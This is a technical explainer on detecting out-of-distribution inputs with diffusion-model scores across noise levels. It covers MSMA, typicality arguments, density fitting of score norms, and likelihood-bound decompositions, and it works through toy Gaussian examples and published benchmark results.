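# Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a diffusion model's scores across noise levels

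## What a diffusion model learns, and how unfamiliar inputs are detected

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a given collection of familiar examples, called the in-distribution (ID) set. A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images or other data by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. To do this, it has to learn, for every amount of noise, which direction an input should move in to become more probable. Since 2020, researchers have used these directions to measure how unfamiliar an input is. Some methods measure the length of the direction vectors, while others measure how the vectors change as the noise grows or how they vary between neighbouring points.

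### The task and its yardstick

Neural networks give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data, which Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, count as a safety problem in robotics, healthcare and finance. A detector should catch such inputs first. It assigns each input a novelty score, a number that is higher for less familiar inputs, and a system that finds the number above some threshold can abstain or ask a person for help. (Papers disagree about the sign. Heng, Thiery and Soh give familiar inputs the higher number, which changes nothing of substance.)

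Building a detector is difficult because only ID examples are available. Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, wanted to find atypical brain development in medical scans, where nobody can list the abnormalities in advance or collect examples of each. ID examples are enough to set the false-alarm rate. If 5% of held-out ID inputs exceed the threshold, about 5% of future ID inputs will too. But ID examples can't be used to estimate how many OOD inputs the detector will miss, because that depends on which OOD inputs it receives. Detectors that need fresh training in each new domain also usually require 50,000 to 200,000 ID examples, according to *Geometry over Density* (2026).

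Researchers compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input. If three ID inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs score 3, 5 and 6, the OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine pairings, so the AUROC is 0.89. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score ID inputs higher than OOD inputs. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare. But it doesn't reflect how rare OOD inputs are, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when nearly all inputs are familiar.

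The test inputs come from public image collections, used in pairs. "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is the ID set and SVHN supplies the OOD inputs. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and SVHN has street photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size and style as CIFAR-10 but of a hundred other categories, CelebA has celebrity faces, and Textures has close-ups of surfaces and patterns. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD pair because the two sets closely resemble each other, while CIFAR-10 against SVHN is a far-OOD pair. The order matters because a method can do well on SVHN against CIFAR-10 but fail on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

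### From predicted noise to the score

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe that many of the detectors inherit. It begins with a forward process that has nothing to learn. Take a clean image $x_0$, shrink it a little, and add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, which is an independent standard normal number for every pixel value:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}.$$

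The timestep $t$ indexes the noise level. Ho, Jain and Abbeel used 1,000 steps, with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0. On their schedule, the image keeps about 28% of its original amplitude at step 500, where the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.96, and less than 1% at step 1,000. Other models leave the image at full strength and add increasing amounts of noise, $x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon$. The formulas below also apply to these models, with $\bar\alpha_t$ set to 1.

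Training is then ordinary regression. Each step draws an image, a timestep and a noise vector, forms $x_t$, and adjusts the network $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. Training requires no image labels.

The network cannot recover the actual noise, because many combinations of clean image and noise produce the same $x_t$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of all the noise vectors that could have led to $x_t$, each weighted by its probability. That average determines the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images after noising to level $t$.

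The derivation is short. The density $p_t(x)$ is an average, over all clean images, of Gaussian bumps centred on $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The log-density of a single bump has the gradient $-(x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0)/\sigma_t^2$, and since $x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0$ is just $\sigma_t\varepsilon$, this equals $-\varepsilon/\sigma_t$. Differentiating the logarithm of the whole mixture averages these gradients over the clean images that could lie behind $x$, with the same weights as before. Hence

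$$\nabla_x \log p_t(x) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x_t = x]}{\sigma_t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) \approx -\sigma_t\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x_t).$$

Noise carries an image away from the data, and the reverse of the predicted noise points back. The score is this reversed prediction divided by $\sigma_t$, so it can grow without limit as the noise shrinks. An ideal network's noise prediction, however, has a root-mean-square length of at most $\sqrt d$ at every noise level, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is why Mahmood and colleagues multiply their scores by the noise level before comparing them.

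The identity holds for an ideal network and for the distribution its training images came from. An OOD image still has a true score, but the network was not trained on such images, so *Geometry over Density* calls the learned score unreliable on them. How much this matters depends on the noise level. At high noise, a house number and a horse look much alike, so the network has been trained on similar inputs. At low noise, an OOD image is far from everything in the training data, and the network is extrapolating. A detector that uses the network's output on OOD images therefore measures some mixture of the distribution's shape and the network's behavior outside that distribution, and a good AUROC does not separate the two.

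The noise prediction also gives an estimate of the clean image, $(x_t-\sigma_t\varepsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$. A separate family of detectors adds noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and takes the difference between the result and the original as the novelty score. This assumes that models restore familiar images better. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) points out that a model may restore OOD inputs equally well or better, which would make the score misleading. This is one reason to examine the noise predictions directly.

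### The path from image to noise

Random noising gives a different $x_t$ with every draw. A deterministic alternative exists, and several detectors depend on it. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, describe noising in continuous time by $dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw$, where $f$ is a steady drift, $g$ sets the strength of the noise and $dw$ is a random increment. They show that an equation without any randomness produces the same distribution of images at every time:

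$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12\,g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

This is the probability-flow equation, and the curve it traces from an image to Gaussian noise is the probability-flow path. Each path differs from any random noising of the same image, but across the whole population of images, both processes give the same distribution at each noise level. The score is the only unknown in the equation, so a trained diffusion model is enough to follow the path in either direction.

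In practice most people follow it with DDIM, the sampler that Song, Meng and Ermon (2020) introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*. It uses the same trained network and a convenient change of scale. Write $\bar x = x_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the image restored to full strength and $\gamma_t = \sigma_t/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ for the noise relative to the image. The path equation becomes

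$$d\bar x = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\,d\gamma_t,$$

so the noise prediction is simply the velocity of the path. Generation runs from large $\gamma$ to zero. DDIM inversion runs the other way and carries an image step by step to noise. Start at the clean image, ask the network for its noise prediction, move a short distance in that direction, and repeat from the new point at the next noise level until the image has dissolved. Each step costs one model evaluation, that is, one pass through the network.

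The procedure always gives the same path for the same image, so the detection statistics collected along the path contain no sampling noise. It can also start from any image, including one that the model would never generate. *InvAD* (2025) builds an anomaly detector on this mapping. The inversion is approximate because each step uses the prediction from its starting point for the whole interval. With few steps, the computed path cuts across bends in the exact path.

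### Why high density is a poor sign of familiarity

Low likelihood is the obvious novelty score, but an unreliable one. A diffusion model's probability-flow equation allows an exact calculation of the log-likelihood of any image, and its training objective provides a lower bound, the ELBO, which takes less computation and is a weighted sum of denoising errors over the noise levels. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that three older families of generative model, when trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN. The same thing happened when models were trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and when they were trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the OOD images given higher likelihood tend to be simpler than the training data. Heng and colleagues confirmed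 that diffusion models have the same weakness for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ho and colleagues found that most of the information their diffusion model needs to encode an image exactly goes on detail that no viewer would notice, which may be part of the reason. A smooth image has little such detail, so it takes little information to encode and gets a high likelihood regardless of what it shows.

A second reason would remain even if the model were perfect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate it with a high-dimensional Gaussian in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. An image of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels has $d = 3072$ values. If each value follows an independent Gaussian centred on mid-grey with variance 1, and $x$ is the image's difference from mid-grey, then the log-density is $-\lVert x\rVert^2/2$ plus a constant,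 and the score is $-x$. The score norm (the length of the score) is therefore the image's distance from the all-grey image.

Density is highest at the all-grey image, but samples almost never come near it. A sample's squared distance from it, $\lVert x\rVert^2$, is a sum of 3,072 independent terms that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The distance is therefore about 55.4, give or take 0.7. Nearly all the probability lies in this thin shell, because the volume at radius $r$ grows like $r^{3071}$, which outweighs the fall in density until $r$ reaches about 55. The all-grey image has a log-density 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample, and a score norm of 0 rather than about 55.

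In information theory, the shell is called the typical set. It consists of the inputs whose negative log-density lies within a small margin of its average, the entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues use this to build a test that rejects inputs whose density is either too low or too high. They observe that earlier methods, which only set a lower threshold on density, could not flag an input for having abnormally high density.

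A detector that flags only large score norms would also miss some OOD inputs. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the score is $\nabla p/p$, so a low density should make it large. But they also describe outliers in a flat region or on a minor peak of their own, where the gradient nearly vanishes although the density is low. The gradient also vanishes at the all-grey image, but there the density is at its highest.

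The noise level decides how visible the anomaly is, and the same Gaussian shows by how much. Add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the image. The ideal noise prediction for a noisy input $x$ is $\sigma x/(1+\sigma^2)$, which gives these lengths:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Typical sample | All-grey image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 54.9 |

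At $\sigma = 10$ the gap of about 0.3 is smaller than the scatter of about 0.7 between noise draws, so a single draw is no longer enough to separate the two.

How far this picture applies to photographs is disputed. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) objects that the typical set is hard to define beyond simple cases such as independent components, and judges that nobody had yet made the idea work for single inputs from general distributions. The objection seems fair, but the detectors need only a statistic that stays within a narrow range for ID inputs and often falls above or below it for others, rather than a full theory of typicality.

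### Fitting the familiar range

Most later detectors therefore compute their statistic for many ID examples, fit a small density model to the values, and call an input unfamiliar if its own value is rare among them, whether it is large or small. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) also gives a practical reason for this: raw values differ between datasets, noise levels and models, so no fixed cut-off works for all of them. Three kinds of density model recur in these detectors.

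A kernel density estimate suits a single number per input. It places a small bell curve of width $b$ on each of the $n$ ID values $s_i$ and averages them,

$$h(s) = \frac{1}{nb}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi\!\left(\frac{s-s_i}{b}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The novelty score is $-\log h(s)$. In the Gaussian example the ID score norms pile up around 55, so a norm of 0 and a norm of 80 both get a high novelty score. The width $b$ is a choice: too narrow and gaps between ID examples look suspicious, too wide and real outliers blend in.

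A Gaussian mixture suits cases with several numbers per input, such as the score norms at ten noise levels. It models the ID vectors as a few clusters, each a multidimensional Gaussian with its own centre, spread and correlations. The novelty score is again the negative log of the fitted density. The correlations can reveal inputs whose norms are ordinary at each noise level but unusual in combination. For example, if ID images with a large norm at one level nearly always have a large norm at the next, an image with a large norm at only the first may be unusual.

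The nearest-neighbour method assumes nothing about the shape of the ID distribution. Its novelty score is the distance from the input's vector to the $k$-th closest ID vector. The method requires storing the ID vectors, and its results depend on how the coordinates are scaled, because a statistic with a wide range will dominate the distance. Mahmood and colleagues tried both a Gaussian mixture and nearest neighbours on their score norms, and found that nearest neighbours worked surprisingly well for such a simple method.

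Fitting these models on the diffusion network's training images can make the fitted range wrong for new ID inputs, because the network may perform slightly better on those images than on new ones from the same source. For this reason, Nalisnick and colleagues used a held-out validation set to choose the threshold of their typicality test.

A density fitted to score norms cannot recover the directional information that the norms discard. In the earlier Gaussian example with 3,072 independent values, a uniform pale image in which every value equals 1 lies at distance $\sqrt{3072}$ from mid-grey. This is exactly on the shell where samples concentrate, so the image's log-density and score norm are both typical. Adding noise does not help to detect it, because the expected squared length of the noise prediction matches that of a genuine sample at every noise level. Yet independent random values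 would never produce a uniform image. This kind of failure is less likely with a model of real photographs, because its scores respond differently to smooth and rough changes in an image, but the norms of those scores still omit their direction.

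## 2020 to 2024: score norms at several noise levels

Multiscale Score Matching Analysis (MSMA), which Mahmood and colleagues presented at ICLR 2021, is an early detector that uses only score norms. It computes an image's score norm at each of ten noise levels and flags the image if that combination of norms is rare among ID images. Several later detectors use MSMA as a baseline or change one of its steps.

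### How MSMA works

The network is a noise-conditional score network, a forerunner of the diffusion model. It takes a noisy image and a noise level and estimates the score. Mahmood and colleagues trained it only on ID images, at $L = 10$ noise levels. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so noise at the largest level, $\sigma = 1$, obscures the image, while noise at the smallest, 0.01, is invisible to the eye. Each level is about 0.6 times the one before it (1, 0.60, 0.36, 0.22, 0.13, ...).

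For a clean image $x$ and its noisy version $\tilde x = x + \sigma\varepsilon$, training minimises

$$\sigma^2\left\lVert s_\theta(\tilde x,\sigma) + \frac{\tilde x - x}{\sigma^2}\right\rVert^2 = \lVert \sigma s_\theta(\tilde x,\sigma) + \varepsilon\rVert^2,$$

averaged over images, noise draws and levels. The weight $\sigma^2$ turns the task into the noise regression that diffusion models use, and $-\sigma s_\theta$ is the noise prediction.

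To build the detector, pass every ID image through the trained network ten times, once per noise level, and record the scaled norms:

$$\eta(x) = \big(\sigma_1\lVert s_\theta(x,\sigma_1)\rVert,\ \dots,\ \sigma_{10}\lVert s_\theta(x,\sigma_{10})\rVert\big).$$

Then fit a density model to these vectors. A new image costs ten model evaluations, and the density model turns its ten numbers into a novelty score. (Mahmood and colleagues call their features L2 norms but square them in the formula, a difference that can change which neighbours are nearest.)

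They tried a Gaussian mixture with 2 to 20 clusters, nearest neighbours with $k = 5$, and a normalising flow. A normalising flow is a neural network that provides a density by learning an invertible map from the data to a standard Gaussian. They fitted all three methods to the score network's training images rather than to held-out ones.

Anyone who reimplements MSMA has to decide whether to add noise to the test image. In the paper's formula, the network receives the image itself along with each noise level, and the paper describes no noising step at test time. The README for Mahmood's code, *Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (published under the name ahsanMah), doesn't mention one either.

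Whether the input is noised or clean changes the numbers a good deal. In the earlier Gaussian example, noising at $\sigma = 10$ made the ideal noise predictions for a typical sample and the all-grey image almost equally long. Without added noise, their lengths are 5.5 and 0. Clean inputs also give the same result on every run. But the network never saw clean images labelled with a high noise level during training, so its output for them is an extrapolation even when the image is ID. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) compares MSMA with other detectors after matching how strongly each one mixes Gaussian noise into the image. Its version of MSMA therefore probably works on noised images, and the results may differ from the original's.

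### Why one noise level is not enough

Mahmood and colleagues first tried a single noise level. They trained a network on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and measured the score norm at the lowest noise level, where the score should be closest to that of the clean data. CIFAR-10 photographs had large norms, as hoped, but handwritten digits from MNIST had about the same norms as the clothing.

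They explain the problem with a one-dimensional distribution. Nearly all the data, the inliers, lie around $x = 10$. The region around 30 is almost empty, and a small separate peak lies at 50. Points at 30 and 50 both count as outliers. Adding noise blurs this density, and as the noise increases, more distant data can influence the slope at a given point.

Some numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose that 99% of the data follow a Gaussian centred on 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and the other 1% follow a Gaussian centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 2. These widths and weights are only illustrative, but the positions and noise levels are those that Mahmood and colleagues used. The exact score norms, without any noise added to the points themselves, are:

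| Noise level $\sigma$ | Inlier at 15 | Thin region, 30 | Separate peak, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.157 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.088 |

At $\sigma = 0.1$, the point at 30 lies on the steep side of the main peak and has four times the norm of the inlier. The point at 50 is at the top of a small separate peak, where the slope is zero. At $\sigma = 10$, the main peak has begun to spread towards 50, but the norm at 50 is almost the same as the inlier's. The small peak merges into the main one only at $\sigma = 20$. The density at 50 then rises towards 10, and the norm is more than seven times the inlier's.

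The largest noise level is unreliable on its own. Mahmood and colleagues found that at $\sigma = 20$ the norms of the thin region overlapped with those of the inliers, which made outliers lying between the two hard to recognise. In the table above, the thin region still stands out at this level, but its lead over the inlier has shrunk from 0.60 to about 0.03, which a small error in a trained network could hide.

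High noise also fills in any gap much narrower than the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$. Suppose the inliers form two tight clusters at 9 and 11, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a point at 10.5 is an outlier. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the outlier's score norm is 25, against 5 for an inlier one standard deviation from the centre of its cluster. At $\sigma = 20$, the clusters merge into one broad hump centred on 10, and the outlier has a smaller norm than the inliers because it is closer to that centre.

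### Height and slope

The score norm measures how steeply the log-density slopes, not how high it is. Mahmood and colleagues infer from the formula $\nabla p/p$ that a high density means a low norm, but this doesn't follow, because the numerator varies too. An exponential distribution, whose density falls as $e^{-x}$, has a score norm of 1 everywhere. In a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, a point one standard deviation from the centre has density $0.24/s$ and score norm $1/s$, so halving $s$ doubles both.

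Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge flat regions and minor peaks as exceptions. In *MULDE*, a paper on detecting unusual events in video, Micorek, Possegger and colleagues (2024) add the valley between two peaks. The slope is zero at the bottom of a valley, as it is at the top of a peak, and they argue that some of these points remain indistinguishable even across a range of noise levels.

Two equal one-dimensional clusters, centred on −5 and 5 and each with a standard deviation of 1, show how serious this objection is. The density at the midpoint is about 134,000 times lower than at the cluster centres, yet by symmetry the score there is zero at every noise level. At $\sigma = 2$ the norm at a cluster centre is also practically zero, so it doesn't distinguish the two points. At $\sigma = 5$ the clusters have merged, and the noise prediction at a cluster centre has a length of about 0.25,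 while the midpoint's is still zero. A density model fitted to norms at both low and high noise could therefore detect the midpoint, because hardly any ID point has a norm of zero at all of these levels. The objection therefore holds for a threshold on the norm, but it holds for MSMA only when the range of noise levels is too narrow or the density fit is too coarse.

Micorek and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the log-density itself. Their network returns a single number for each input and noise level, and they train it so that the gradient of this number matches the gradient of the negative log-density. The number then equals the negative log-density up to an unknown constant. They evaluate it at several noise levels and fit a Gaussian mixture to the results, much as in MSMA. This requires a specially trained network, since an ordinary diffusion model returns only the score.

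Their inputs are feature vectors extracted from videos, and the advantage might not carry over to raw pixels. If each point in the two-cluster example had 3,071 additional coordinates, all independent standard Gaussians, moving the first coordinate from a cluster to the midpoint would change the squared score norm by about 1 on average. The standard deviation of the squared norm across ID samples is 78. The same move would change the log-density by about 11, against a standard deviation of 39, so neither statistic would reliably detect it.

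The faulty inference does less harm to MSMA because the density fit also flags unusually small norms. Experiments must determine whether OOD images have unusual norms at all.

### Results on images

Mahmood and colleagues obtained these AUROCs with the same ten noise levels throughout:

| ID set against OOD set | Gaussian mixture | Normalising flow | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.955 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
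| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, resized | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN, resized | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| FashionMNIST against MNIST | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.693 |

Plain likelihoods had failed badly at telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest-neighbour version wrongly accepts 4.1% of the house numbers and the mixture version 11.4%. Mahmood and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.83 for an older detector that used the gradient norm of a single energy-based model, without noise levels. The two methods use different networks, so the gap can't be attributed to the extra noise levels alone.

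The results on TinyImageNet (photographs of 200 kinds of object) and LSUN (photographs of scenes) are close to perfect. They also beat the detector ODIN, which scored 0.985 and 0.992 using a trained image classifier and settings tuned on 1,000 images from each OOD set. But the images had been shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves traces that a detector could use to flag them even if it missed their unfamiliar content.

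MSMA gave its weakest results on FashionMNIST against MNIST, the example that had motivated using several noise levels. They were still far better than plain likelihood, for which Mahmood and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.089. A method that compares the likelihoods of two models had reported 0.994, but it was tuned for the task, and Mahmood and colleagues could not reproduce the figure with its published code. They did not tune MSMA's settings. In *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Goodier and Campbell (2023) quote MSMA at 0.693 on this pair and 0.991 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Both figures are for the nearest-neighbour version, which is the best of the three versions on the photographs and the worst on FashionMNIST.

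That reversal is a practical problem because choosing the wrong density model lowers AUROC by up to 0.13, and the right choice depends on the OOD inputs, so it can't be made from ID examples alone. The reversal also means that a single published result for MSMA may reflect the density model as much as the score norms.

Mahmood and colleagues also tested how the number of noise levels affects detection. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 1, 3, 10, 15 and 20 levels and measured detection on a pool of 48,925 images from TinyImageNet, LSUN and a third collection of scenes. Ten levels were about the best. Three were too few, and going beyond ten made little difference. The single-level network used only $\sigma = 1$, so its poor result shows that one high level is inadequate but not how well one low or middle level would have done. The standard version separates this pool almost perfectly,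 so the test gives little guidance for near-OOD images.

In a second test, Mahmood and colleagues kept ten noise levels and set the largest to 0.5, 1, 2 or 10. The default of 1 did best. This seems to conflict with the one-dimensional example, where the outlier became visible only once the noise reached half the distance between it and the inliers. Two images of 3,072 pixel values that differ by 0.3 at each value are about 17 apart, so by that rule $\sigma$ would need to be about 8. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that $\sigma = 1$ is already large for pixel values between 0 and 1. Another possible reason is that spreading ten levels over a wider range leaves fewer of them at low noise. Either way, MSMA probably doesn't work on images by using heavy blurring to reach distant outliers.

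The mixture version was also tested on brain scans, with 9- to 11-year-olds as the ID set. Its AUROC fell as the other children's ages approached that range, from 0.999 on one-year-olds to 0.997 on two-year-olds, 0.961 on four-year-olds and 0.950 on six-year-olds. The younger children's scans came from a different study, so differences in scanning may have contributed to the separation.

### From pixels to categories

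A score is a gradient, which is undefined for a table column that holds categories such as "married" or "single". In *Anomaly Detection via Gumbel Noise Score Matching*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2023) replace each category with a list of probabilities that can change smoothly, so that a score can be defined.

Suppose a column has $K$ possible categories. The starting point is a vector $\alpha$ with a value near 1 for the true category and a tiny positive value for each of the others. For each category $k$, draw a random number $G_k$ from the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with the convenient property that adding it to log-probabilities and picking the largest total amounts to drawing a category at random. Then divide by a temperature $\lambda$ and normalise so that the probabilities sum to 1:

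$$\tilde x_k = \frac{\log\alpha_k + G_k}{\lambda} - \log\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log\alpha_j + G_j}{\lambda}\right).$$

The result is a list of log-probabilities. A temperature near zero leaves nearly all the probability on one category, and a high temperature spreads it evenly. The temperature therefore plays the part that $\sigma$ plays for images. The score of this noise distribution is

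$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \tilde x_k}\log p_\lambda(\tilde x\mid\alpha) = -\lambda + \lambda K\,\mathrm{softmax}(\log\alpha-\lambda\tilde x)_k,$$

where softmax exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by their sum. Substituting the definition of $\tilde x$ turns the softmax term into $\mathrm{softmax}(-G)_k$. At a given temperature the training target thus depends only on the random numbers drawn, just as it depends only on $\varepsilon$ in the Gaussian case, and a network can learn to estimate the noise from the noisy input.

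The rest of the method is MSMA, with 20 temperatures between 2 and 20 and a Gaussian mixture fitted to the 20 norms. Temperatures below 2 caused numerical trouble. Numeric columns can keep Gaussian noise, so one network can handle tables with mixed column types. Mahmood and colleagues tested the method against four other detectors on seven datasets. They measured average precision, the share of flagged items that are anomalies, averaged over thresholds. Ranking items at random gives an average precision equal to the share of anomalies in the test set.

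| Dataset | Share of anomalies | Best other detector | Gumbel method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.56 | 0.672 | 0.656 |
| Census | 0.40 | 0.412 | 0.478 |
| Chess | 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| CMC | 0.17 | 0.250 | 0.259 |
| Probe | 0.41 | 0.954 | 0.975 |
| Solar | 0.30 | 0.722 | 0.633 |
| U2R | 0.04 | 0.712 | 0.824 |

The Gumbel method's clearest success was on U2R, a set of network-intrusion records in which anomalies are rare. Its lead on Census looks similar, but it was only modestly better than chance there, and the other detectors were hardly better than chance. On Bank and CMC, the differences between methods are smaller than the variation between training runs, and on Solar a simple statistical method was clearly better. Training took up to a day, while the simplest alternatives took seconds. The method is worth trying on a new table of categorical data, but it is not an obvious first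 choice.

The same network design can also check the output of other models. In image segmentation, a model assigns a category such as "dog" or "background" to every pixel. Mahmood and colleagues trained a score network on photographs paired with correct segmentations, then used it to rank a separate model's 1,449 segmentations from most to least anomalous. The top 50 were mostly obvious failures, with large objects missing or labelled as background. Within those 50, segmentations with higher novelty scores tended to match the correct ones less closely. Mahmood and colleagues did not report how well the scores tracked quality in the other 1,399.

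### Locating the unusual region

A single novelty score for a whole image doesn't show a doctor where to look. The model's score has a component for every pixel, but MSMA loses this spatial information by taking the norm over the entire image. In *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2024) take the norms over small patches instead.

They also replaced the ten-level network with a continuous-time diffusion model, which can evaluate the score at any noise level within its range, so users can choose the levels after training. The range ran from $\sigma = 0.06$ to 545. They set the upper end near the largest distance between training scans, following the usual advice for generating images. The original MSMA used a much lower default of 1.

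Whether a patch is normal depends on its position and on the rest of the image. A second network therefore summarises the whole scan, and a normalising flow estimates the density of each patch's norms given that summary and the patch's position. The negative log of this density for each patch gives a map of the unusual regions.

Mahmood and colleagues trained the system on 1,320 three-dimensional brain scans of typically developing children, then used software to insert artificial lesions into 165 others. The system found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked overlapped with a lesion. A method that adds noise to a scan, restores it with the same diffusion model and compares the result with the original found 68% of the lesions, and 17% of its marked regions were correct. They also tried to use a standard technique for explaining neural networks to trace ordinary MSMA's novelty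 score back to the pixels responsible. That found only 43% of the lesions, and 16% of its marked regions were correct, so the gain seems to come from modelling the patches directly.

These figures are probably optimistic. For every scan and every method, Mahmood and colleagues chose the threshold that best matched the known lesions, which is impossible for a new patient whose lesions aren't known. They counted any overlap as a hit, which favours methods that mark too large an area, as they report theirs tends to do. They also increased the intensity of the artificial lesions by 50%. A strong local change in brightness is a low-level difference, and real disease can be much subtler.

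## 2023: the likelihood bound taken one noise level at a time

A score norm depends only on the network's prediction. But someone who adds the noise to an image also knows what the network should predict, so they can measure its error. The sum of these denoising errors over all noise levels makes up the likelihood bound (ELBO). This total is an unreliable novelty score, and separating the errors by noise level helps show why. In 2023, two groups built detectors that compare noise levels with one another.

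### The bound as a sum of errors

At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner image. The bound compares this Gaussian with the one that somebody who knew the clean image would write down, and adds a penalty for the difference, called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If both Gaussians have the same variance, the penalty is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice that variance. The centres differ only because the network has to estimate the noise, so each penalty is a multiple of a squared denoising error:

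$$-\log p(x_0) \;\le\; C + \sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\lVert \varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 .$$

$C$ stands for terms at the two ends of the process that vary little between images. The weights $w_t$ depend only on the noise schedule. When the steps are small, $w_t$ is close to the change in $\log\gamma$ over the step, where $\gamma$ is again the noise relative to the image. Every doubling of $\gamma$ therefore has the same total weight, no matter how many timesteps it takes.

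The Gaussian example gives a check on this formula. If each of the $d$ pixel values has variance 1, the ideal network's expected squared error on an image $x_0$ is

$$\frac{d+\gamma^2\lVert x_0\rVert^2}{(1+\gamma^2)^2}.$$

Only the second term in the numerator depends on the image. Its sum over all noise levels, with the weights above, is $\lVert x_0\rVert^2/2$, which is exactly the image's contribution to the negative log-density.

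Diffusion models are usually trained without these weights, and Goodier and Campbell write the bound itself as an unweighted average over timesteps. That average is a good training objective, but it can rank images differently from the true bound.

### How errors and score norms are related

The noise $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the prediction $\varepsilon_\theta$ and the error $\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta$. Its expected squared length is $d$, so

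$$d = \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_\theta\cdot(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta)\big].$$

For an ideal network on ID images, the last term is zero, because the network predicts the average of the possible noise vectors for each noisy image, and the errors around that average have mean zero. The expected squared noise prediction and the expected squared error therefore add up to $d$ at every noise level. Averaged over the ID set, the score norms and the denoising errors thus carry the same information, and one is large where the other is small.

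The identity fails for OOD images. The network still predicts the average noise that would explain the input if the image came from the ID set, but it didn't, so the errors no longer average to zero.

Suppose that the OOD set consists of low-contrast images, whose pixel values have variance 0.25 instead of 1, and add noise with $\sigma = 1$. The ideal network for the ID set predicts half of its input, $(x_0+\varepsilon)/2$, which leaves an error of $(\varepsilon-x_0)/2$. Both have the same expected squared length, a quarter of the combined variance of image and noise:

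| Input | Squared noise prediction | Squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, variance 1 | $0.5d$ | $0.5d$ | $d$ |
| OOD, variance 0.25 | $0.3125d$ | $0.3125d$ | $0.625d$ |

At this noise level and every other, the network denoises the OOD images better than the ID images, and its predictions for them are shorter. For images with 3,072 pixel values, the average log-density of the low-contrast set is 1,152 higher than that of the ID set.

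A detector that treats large errors or large norms as signs of novelty will rank these two sets in the wrong order. Both statistics still separate the sets, so a density fit to either one would easily flag the low-contrast images. For example, the length of the noise prediction is about 31.0 for the low-contrast images and 39.2 for the ID images, with a scatter of only about 0.5.

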